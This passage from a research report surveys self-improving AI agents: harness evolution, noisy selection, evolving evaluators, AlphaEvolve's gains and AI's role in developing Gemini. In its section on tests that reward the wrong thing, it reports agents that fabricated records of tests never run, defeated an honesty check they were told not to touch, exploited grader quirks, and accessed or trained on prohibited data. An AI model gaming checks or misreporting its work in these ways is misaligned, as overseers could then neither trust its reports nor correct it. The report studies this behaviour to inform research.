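| Harness | Original weights | After first training | After retraining |
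|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 30 | 35 | – |
| Revised | 38 | 34 | 42 |

The first training added 5 solved tasks and the revised harness added 8. Together they solved 34 tasks, fewer than the 43 they would have solved if the gains had added up. Astra then retrained the model on examples collected with the revised harness, which raised the total to 42.

The training examples are records of a model using a particular harness, so the model learns habits that suit that harness's tools and formats. For example, a model that has learned to log in before every request might waste steps once the harness logs in automatically.

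Differences of four or five tasks could be noise, but the same problem was much clearer in a comparison of 35 systems with trained weights. Moving those weights to the reference harness cut their average score from 19.8% to 2.6%. The same harness raised the score of the ordinary instruction-trained model from 30.2% to 37.8%. A loop that improves both the weights and the harness may therefore have to retrain whenever it substantially changes the harness.

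The researcher also has to give up on an approach at the right time. When training didn't help on terminal work, Qwen3.8-max made a larger training set and tried again. Astra dropped training after it lowered the score in one comparison. The two runs finished with nearly the same result, so the extra training gave Qwen no advantage.

### A better harness or more attempts?

A search over harnesses runs its agents on many tasks, and the same computation could pay for more attempts at each task instead. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, a different group from the one behind the Huxley-Gödel Machine, compared four ways of spending a budget of five attempts per task:

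- make five independent attempts and choose one;
- make five attempts in sequence, each revising the last;
- evolve one shared harness over five rounds;
- rewrite the harness separately for each task between attempts.

The experiment used the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and averaged two runs with each of three models. In one version, the agents had to judge their own work. In the other, they could use the tasks' tests, and a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

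| Method | No tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Attempts in sequence | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Shared evolved harness | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness rewritten for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

The shared evolved harness ranked last of the four methods in both versions. With tests available, a single attempt with an evolved harness succeeded 69.7% of the time, about two points more than with the original, so most of the rise to 79.0% came from having five attempts.

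This comparison is a little unfair to evolution, because a good harness can be reused on new tasks while extra attempts cost money every time. So Wang and colleagues also evolved a harness on 45 tasks, used 10 more to choose the best version, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2%, the same as before evolution. With about 200 attempts each before and after evolution, the test could have missed a gain of a few points. It also covered only one evolution method and five rounds, far fewer than the Darwin Gödel Machine's 80.

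Reuse can be worthwhile when the gains do transfer. In *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, GPT-5.5 wrote a reusable skill that raised its accuracy on new tasks by 15.1 percentage points and cut the cost of each task from $1.29 to about $1.02. Over five tasks, the cost of writing the skill cancelled this saving, but over 50 tasks the average cost, including writing the skill, would be about $1.05 per task. Claude Opus 4.8 gained the most accuracy, but its cost rose from $1.37 to $1.87 per task.

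Wang and colleagues got much better results from harness changes in unfamiliar games. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to work out the rules of a visual game by playing it. With the same limit on actions, letting the agent rewrite its harness during play raised the average score over 25 games from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8, and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra. The agents wrote tools to do things like compare successive screens. Scores rose less on five longer simulation games, from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4.

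Wang and colleagues suggest that harness changes helped in the games because these left plenty of room for improvement and gave detailed feedback. On Terminal-Bench, a simple harness may already be enough for most tasks that the model can solve. But the agent wrote each harness for use in only one game, so the gains in the games don't show that finding improvements for one game made it easier to find them for the next.

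### Lucky candidates

A search can also stall because it fails to keep the good changes it finds. Suppose an agent solves half of all tasks and a model proposes 20 patches. Two would raise the success rate to 60%, and the other 18 would lower it to 45%. The search keeps every patched agent that solves more than half of its test tasks. On average, it keeps:

| Test tasks per agent | Helpful patches | Harmful patches |
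|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 0.01 |

Almost four fifths of the patches that a test with 10 tasks keeps make the agent worse. The problem grows as helpful patches become rarer. If only one patch in 20 helps, a test with 100 tasks keeps 1.0 helpful patch and 2.6 harmful ones. Smaller improvements add to the problem because they take more work to score.

*The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested several real methods of choosing between skills, which are written instructions for an agent, using 100 collected skills and Terminal-Bench tasks. Choosing by the result of one attempt picked the better of two skills 49.7% of the time, about the same as chance. Language models that read the full record of an attempt did no better.

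A retest of every version of the agents from 16 searches used eight attempts per task, where the searches had used one. Scores had appeared to rise by between 6.9 and 9.0 points during the searches. On retesting, the changes ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2, because the searches had mostly picked versions that scored well by luck.

Zeng and colleagues argue that the main difficulty is recognising good proposals, not producing them. In another pool of 100 skills, the best solved 57.5% of its 160 trials, compared with an average of 49.2%. Chance alone could explain that 8.3-point lead, because if all the skills were equally good and every trial were a coin toss, the best score would still beat the average by about 10 points.

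To allow for luck, Zeng and colleagues compared the pool with a simulated one in which all the skills were equally good. When they chose the best skill for each task, the real pool scored about 3.3 points higher. So some proposals are better, but only slightly, and larger improvements would help as much as more accurate tests.

The same noise makes it hard to compare search methods. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of Δ points at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

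N = 2 × (2.8/Δ)² × V

independent runs, where V is the variance of the result from one run. On Terminal-Bench, a result typically has a standard deviation of about 4.1 points, so V is about 17. In nine papers that Zeng and colleagues surveyed, the new method's median lead over its strongest rival was 3.4 points. Detecting a difference that small would take about 23 runs of each method. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench was also 3.4 points.

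These findings don't apply equally to every search. The tests of selection used only Terminal-Bench, with just one or two attempts per task. When a program's score is exact or easy to measure again, as with some GPU code, evolution has steadily accumulated gains.

Large differences can also be detected despite the noise. Two agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive came from attempts to add finer file editing, and they scored 23.3% and 40.5%. The system tests an agent on 140 more tasks if it solves over 40% of its first 60 and ranks among the top two. But Zhang and colleagues include the first 60 in the final score, so good luck on those tasks still raises it. An agent that scored 10 points too high by luck on the first 60 tasks would still be 3 points too high on all 200.

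Repeating the same tasks also reduces the luck that comes from random variation between attempts, but an agent may still suit those tasks unusually well. In the Astra run described above, the final system solved 42 of the 51 tasks used for selection but only 22 of 51 in the final test. In one of Opus 5's runs, the chosen system averaged 66% over 22 repeats of the selection tasks but scored 49% in the final test. Random variation can't explain much of the second drop, although the test tasks may have been harder.

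### Tests that run out or reward the wrong thing

A fixed benchmark becomes less informative as agents approach a perfect score. If a change halves an agent's failures and raises its score from 50% to 75%, the gain is twice its standard error with about 28 tasks per agent. Halving failures at 95%, which raises the score to 97.5%, requires about 460 tasks per agent to reach the same threshold.

A high score can also come from exploiting the test. Zeng and colleagues examined reported gains of 10 to 40 points, which are too large to be noise. Adding one sentence to the original agent's instructions reproduced a median of 90% of the reported gain across 27 combinations of model and benchmark. The sentence usually exploited a quirk of the test, such as a grader that accepted only one answer format. When they repaired the tests, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

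Noise in the test makes this problem worse because it can hide a real improvement of two points, but not a shortcut that works on nearly every task. The search is therefore more likely to keep shortcuts than modest improvements that later rounds could build on.

Sakana AI helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, and its account of the system, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, describes a more troubling example in which agents made up records of tests they had never run. The developers then asked the system to fix this and scored it on its honesty about using tools. Some versions reduced the problem, but another got a perfect score by defeating the check, despite instructions not to interfere with it. The developers caught this because the archive records every change. Otherwise, the search could have chosen that version as a parent because of its false score.

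More capable agents don't necessarily cheat more. In AIDE², the rate of reward hacking fell during evolution. *CoEvoBench* confirmed violations in 22 of its 75 runs. All 22 involved access to prohibited data, and in six the researcher also trained on it. The two strongest researchers accounted for only two of the 22, and Astra for none. But a loop that runs for many rounds gives rare cheating more chances to appear, and selection can then spread it.

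### Evolving the tests

One answer is to let the tests change as the agents improve. POET did this in 2019 with its obstacle courses. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future work on the Darwin Gödel Machine evolve the tasks alongside the agents.

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, evolve the evaluators too. The name comes from a hypothesis in biology that species have to keep adapting because their competitors do. In the coding version, one agent writes patches and another reviews them, and the search improves both:

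1. For a fixed period, one reviewer scores all the patches, while the benchmark's own tests also count.
2. Meanwhile, the search develops rival reviewers and tests them on patches with known outcomes.
3. At the end of the period, the best reviewer takes over.
4. The search deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer, because scores from different reviewers aren't comparable.

The fixed set of known outcomes stops the coder and reviewer from drifting into agreement about bad work. If every reviewer's measured accuracy is within η points of its true accuracy, a replacement can be at most 2η points less accurate than the reviewer it replaces. For example, if η is 2, the largest possible loss is 4 points. But the set of known outcomes can run out, so the search can penalise a new reviewer for accepting bad work that fooled the old one.

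On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the coder evolved with a changing evaluator solved 82.1% of new tasks, compared with 75.0% for the coder evolved with a fixed one. At the same cost, the two searches performed about equally until the fixed-evaluator search stopped improving, while the other continued to improve. On Polyglot the lead was smaller, 71.7% to 69.9%. A changing evaluator may therefore delay a plateau, although repeating the searches would strengthen the evidence.

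Iacob and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to POET. Agents wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and the search gradually put larger obstacles in the robot's path. The final test was jumping, which the search never scored. All five searches with growing obstacles produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of five without them. The average score was 0.365 with growing obstacles and 0.306 without. The difference in success rates could easily be luck, because if eight of the ten searches were going to succeed anyway, both failures would fall in the group without growing obstacles 22% of the time. People planned the obstacles in advance, whereas POET generated its own.

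### Dropping the scores

ELITE avoids the problem of choosing by benchmark scores because it merges several edited versions of an agent without scoring any of them. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* reports that skipping benchmark tests let ELITE attempt 16.35 self-modifications an hour, 28 times as many as the Darwin Gödel Machine. An ELITE run took 4.9 hours and cost about $8, while a Darwin Gödel Machine run took 43 hours and cost $45.

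ELITE's results suggest that slow testing isn't the main reason that gains shrink, because its search used no scores and its gains still shrank. In the run that its developers examined most closely, the first accepted update raised the score on SWE-bench Pro from 60.0% to 81.7%, which was about four fifths of the total gain, much as in *CoEvoBench*. Four more updates brought it to 86.7%, with two declines along the way that the search couldn't detect without scores.

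That first jump was probably large more because the original harness was weak than because of how ELITE merges ideas. Six of the seven edited versions that went into the first update scored between 76.7% and 83.3% on their own, so almost any sensible repair seems to have fixed the same large weakness. The seventh scored 3.3%, so checking that an agent runs doesn't guarantee that it still works well.

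When ELITE started with an established harness and Claude Opus 5.5, its score rose from 71.7% to 73.3% after one accepted update, 80.0% after three and 83.3% after six. The first update added 1.6 points, the next two averaged about 3.4 each, and the next three averaged 1.1. The first update therefore doesn't always bring a large gain, but the gains in this run didn't keep growing either.

None of these approaches, from POET to ELITE, has shown sustained acceleration. The Red Queen Gödel Machine comes closest to addressing the problem, because a better reviewer could help the search find better coders, and most of its accepted code changes affected parts that the coder and reviewer share. Swapping an early reviewer with a late one could test whether reviewer improvements help the search find better coders.

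## Whether evolved gains reach the base model

Most of the self-rewriting agents described so far do not change the base model, so someone else has to train a better one. Evolution could help by changing a model's weights directly, as evolution strategies do, or by improving the code, chips and learning rules that people use to train models by gradient descent. Google has the longest public record with the second approach, mainly through AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves programs.

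### How AlphaEvolve works

A person gives AlphaEvolve a starting program, marks the parts it may change, and supplies an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate and returns one or more scores. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the evaluator as the fitness function. The starting program can be crude as long as it runs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop with five steps:

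1. The system picks a parent program from an archive, along with some other programs as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background material.
3. A language model proposes edits, each giving a passage of code to find and its replacement.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program and scores it.
5. The new program goes into the archive with its scores.

The 2025 version of AlphaEvolve used two language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick proposals and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for fewer but better ones. AlphaEvolve can also test candidates in stages, so that programs that fail the easy tests never reach the ones that take more compute.

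AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of proposals, while its predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions. AlphaEvolve can therefore use about 100 hours of computing to test a single candidate. On one machine, such a test would delay the next generation by about four days, but 100 machines could finish it in about an hour if the work divides evenly.

AlphaEvolve can change parts of its own search process, including the instructions in its prompts, which it evolves in a separate archive. For many mathematics problems, it also evolved search programs instead of answers. Each program had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best answer so far. The best early programs were good at making large gains from a poor answer, and later ones at making fine adjustments. A search can therefore replace its search programs as further improvement gets harder, even if the underlying language model stays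 the same.

### Gains on Google's own systems

Training a large model involves multiplying huge matrices, and a chip has to divide each multiplication into smaller pieces. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide them. Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that this sped up an important kernel by 23% and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. In a separate result, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49.

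The 23% speedup cuts this kernel's running time by about 19%. Since that saves 1% of the whole training run, the kernel must originally have taken up about 5% of it. Even an infinitely fast version would therefore save only about 5%.

AlphaEvolve also wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity, and by May 2025 Google had been using it for over a year. Another change sped up FlashAttention, a kernel used in many language models, by up to 32.5%. Google DeepMind also reports that AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimise a kernel from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments.

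AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google put the change into a forthcoming version of its AI chip, the TPU. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, the lab's chief scientist, called one of its circuits an example of "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". The update does not include figures for how much faster or cheaper the circuit makes the chips. It reports that AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, which had previously taken people months.

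Some outside companies gained much more than 1%. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. Schrödinger, which makes software for chemistry, trained and ran its models of atomic forces about four times as fast. These gains may be larger because fewer engineers had already worked on that code. Companies are also more likely to publicise their successes than searches that found nothing.

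### What a 1% saving adds

A faster kernel does the same calculation in less time, so it doesn't make the finished model better unless Google uses the saved time for more training. A run that took 100 days now takes 99, so if Google still trains for the full 100 days, it can do 1.01% more training.

That saving would raise a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 0.065 points, according to Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of how the index rises with effective compute. The 16-point rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8 is about 245 times as large.

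Larger savings add up much faster. If each one cuts the remaining training time by the same percentage, this is how many it takes to double or triple the training that a budget buys:

| Cut in training time | Savings needed to double training | Savings needed to triple training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 110 |
| 5% | 14 | 22 |
| 10% | 7 | 11 |
| 20% | 4 | 5 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 |

To match the yearly tripling of algorithmic efficiency through 1% cuts in training time, AlphaEvolve would have to find one every 3.3 days. If it found one a month, each would have to cut training time by about 9%. Nearly all of these savings would have to come from other parts of the training process, because further improvements to the kernel it sped up could save only a few per cent more.

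The 0.7% from data-centre scheduling could benefit Gemini more than the faster kernel, because it is a share of all Google's computing. If Gemini's training used a tenth of Google's capacity and received all the capacity the new scheduling rule recovered, it would have 7% more compute. But the rule raises capacity only once. A company that doubled its capacity every year by buying chips would add another 0.7% in less than four days.

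### Closed loops and strong loops

AlphaEvolve is part of a closed loop. Gemini proposes programs, some of those programs speed up Gemini's training, and a later Gemini can propose the next ones. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve does better with better language models, so improving Gemini can improve the search. FunSearch got no benefit from larger models, so in a similar loop built on it, improvements to the model would not have improved the search.

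A closed loop can still be very weak. If a 1% saving helps AlphaEvolve find only another 0.02% that it would otherwise have missed, and later gains shrink in the same proportion, the total is about 1.02%. Even the multiplier of about 2.3 estimated for the AI industry, which counts all kinds of AI help with research, would turn 1% into about 2.3%.

The loop is also slow because a faster kernel can speed up only later training runs, and a better circuit has no benefit until Google manufactures the chip.

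Saving engineers' time could matter more than the 1%. Suppose kernel work takes up 5% of a lab's engineering time and AlphaEvolve makes it five times as fast. That frees 4% of engineering time for other research. This is another kind of feedback, but it also shrinks as AlphaEvolve takes over the work, because the engineers can't save more than the original 5%.

### Evolving the learning rule

A better learning rule could have a larger effect than a faster kernel because it changes how much a model learns from each training step. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to evolve such rules from empty programs in *AutoML-Zero*. Each program had three parts, which set up its memory, made predictions and learned from its errors. Mutations inserted, deleted or altered basic mathematical operations. In each round, the search copied and mutated the best of a small random group and removed the oldest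 program.

On simple image-classification tasks, the search rediscovered small neural networks trained by gradient descent. It also found some familiar refinements. When training examples were scarce, for example, it evolved a program that added noise, which helps prevent overfitting. This shows that evolution can find a learning rule without starting from a human one, but the best programs mostly recombined ideas researchers already knew.

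Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) started from a better program in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes of weight. Their search started with AdamW, a standard optimiser, and evolved its code. The search tested candidates on small models and retested promising ones on larger models. The researchers then simplified the result by hand into an optimiser called Lion. Leaving out a term that gradually shrinks the weights, its update is

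c = 0.9m + 0.1g

θ_new = θ − η · sign(c)

m_new = 0.99m + 0.01g

Here θ is a weight, g is its current gradient, m is a running average of past gradients, and η is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction, so weights with c values of 0.002 and 3 both move down by η. Lion stores one running average per weight instead of the two that AdamW stores, which saves 4 gigabytes of memory for a billion weights at four bytes per number.

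Image models trained on one very large dataset reached the same accuracy with Lion as with AdamW, using up to five times less computing. A fivefold saving is equivalent to about 160 successive savings of 1%, so one good learning rule can save more computing than many faster kernels. But Lion's advantage depended on the task and on how many examples the model processed at once, and in some of the tests it was small or not statistically significant. For language models, Lion did about as well as the standard optimiser or somewhat better. The fivefold saving is therefore a best case, not a reasonable estimate for training a new Gemini model.

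*Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that discovered rules for reinforcement learning. Normally, people decide what an agent should learn to predict, such as the total reward it can expect from each position in a game. Here a second network, the meta-network, takes in the agent's actions, predictions and rewards, and sets targets for the agent's outputs. The agent then adjusts its weights by gradient descent to bring its outputs closer to those targets. The outer loop calculates how a small change to the meta-network would affect the agent's later rewards, and it adjusts the meta-network by gradient descent too.

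Both levels therefore use gradients. The outer loop trains many agents at once in different games and combines the results from all of them into one update. The agents resemble an evolving population, but the loop doesn't select some as parents and discard the rest.

The rule that Oh and colleagues discovered on 57 Atari games outscored leading hand-designed methods on those games and also worked well on games not used to discover it. A second rule, discovered on 103 environments, generally did better than the first on unfamiliar tasks. These results support Clune's prediction that learned components will replace hand-made learning rules, but they are not evidence for evolution, because both rules were found with gradients. Evolution is still useful where gradients don't work, as in AutoML-Zero, which searches over programs made of discrete instructions.

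None of these three cases closes the loop. Lion and the discovered reinforcement-learning rules make better learners, but those learners classify images or play games and can't search for the next learning rule. A lab would close the loop if it used a rule like these to train a language model that then proposed better rules.

### AI's part in developing Gemini

In November 2026 Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has led Google DeepMind since August, told the *Financial Times* that advances in recursive self-improvement lay behind Gemini's recent gains and more frequent releases, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*. He was using the term for a much broader loop, which The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes as AI systems helping scientists design, train, debug and improve later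 systems.

Kavukcuoglu said on the lab's own podcast on 19 November that AI agents now control part of the computing set aside for developing the next Gemini. Faisal (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* that the agents decide which experiments to run, manage the budgets and do the work. The lab doesn't reward the agents' written reasoning during training, so that people can read what an agent really intends before it acts. Kavukcuoglu said that full recursive self-improvement was still far away.

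This goes well beyond AlphaEvolve's loop, because the agents choose experiments as well as improve programs that people have chosen. But Radar Digital notes that Google hasn't disclosed how much computing the agents control or how much of Gemini's improvement comes from automated research. An agent can also run experiments without using evolution, for example by planning them one at a time as a human researcher would.

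The faster releases are weak evidence of a faster loop. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since October, called Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. The rounds would be very short if each model helped build the next, but all four may belong to a single round if they are different versions from the same research effort.

### Dividing the credit

AI progress as a whole has been very fast. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in November 2026 that the length of task that models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people, and counts a model as able to do tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. Computing power, data, gradient training, human research and AI tools that don't use evolution all contribute to this trend.

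Spending on computing has grown at the same time, partly because companies hope AI will improve itself. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, called the industry's trillion-dollar investment a bet on AI that makes better AI, according to The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for*. If models improve faster after this investment, the extra chips could be the cause even if the self-improvement loop is weak.

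Evolution's share of the yearly growth in a lab's effective compute could be small. If a lab uses four times as much computing as it did a year ago, and better methods make each unit three times as useful, its effective compute has grown twelvefold. These gains multiply, so we can compare them by their logarithms. On that measure, a 1% saving from evolutionary search would account for 0.4% of the year's growth, and one such saving every month would account for about 5%.

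However, there may be no single correct share of the improvement to credit to evolution, because the causes can depend on one another. Suppose a model scores 40. More computing power alone would raise its score to 50, evolved training methods alone would raise it to 42, and both together would raise it to 60. Evolution adds 2 points if we count it first and 10 if we count it last. AlphaEvolve probably interacts with computing power in this way, because more computing power trains better language models, and AlphaEvolve works better with better models.

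People also contribute to gains that look automatic. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead it to valid solutions. Novikov and colleagues sometimes got better matrix-multiplication methods by putting their own ideas into the starting program. If an expert takes three months to write a good evaluator and AlphaEvolve then finds a solution in two days, the time reported for the discovery should include the three months.

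Even the automatic part may not all be due to evolution, because Gemini might find many of the same improvements without an archive of earlier programs. Novikov and colleagues tested this by repeatedly giving the language model the original program instead of evolved ones. This version did worse at finding matrix-multiplication methods and at a sphere-packing problem, so building on earlier programs helped there. They didn't make the same comparison for the kernels used to train Gemini.

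A lab could measure evolution's contribution more directly by randomly assigning each of a large set of optimisation problems to either AlphaEvolve or the same language model making independent proposals. Both methods would need the same evaluators, computing budget and amount of human help. The difference in the savings they found would be evolution's contribution to the tools.

The lab could test whether that contribution reaches the base model by training two models with the same data, staff and computing budget. One would use every evolved kernel and learning rule, and the other would use the best versions found without evolution. Testing one small saving at a time would take too many test tasks. If 1% more training raised a model's success rate from 50% to 50.1%, each model would need about two million tasks for the difference to be twice its standard error.

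The lab could then run a swap test for base models by using each model to propose programs in AlphaEvolve, with the same starting programs and budget. If the model trained with evolved methods found larger savings, the gains from evolution would have fed back into the search. The lab would have to repeat the test with later models to see whether the advantage grew.

Training two frontier models just for this comparison would be extremely expensive. Smaller models would make it affordable, but a learning rule that works well on a small model may lose its advantage on a large one. The search that found Lion had to keep retesting its candidates on larger models for this reason.
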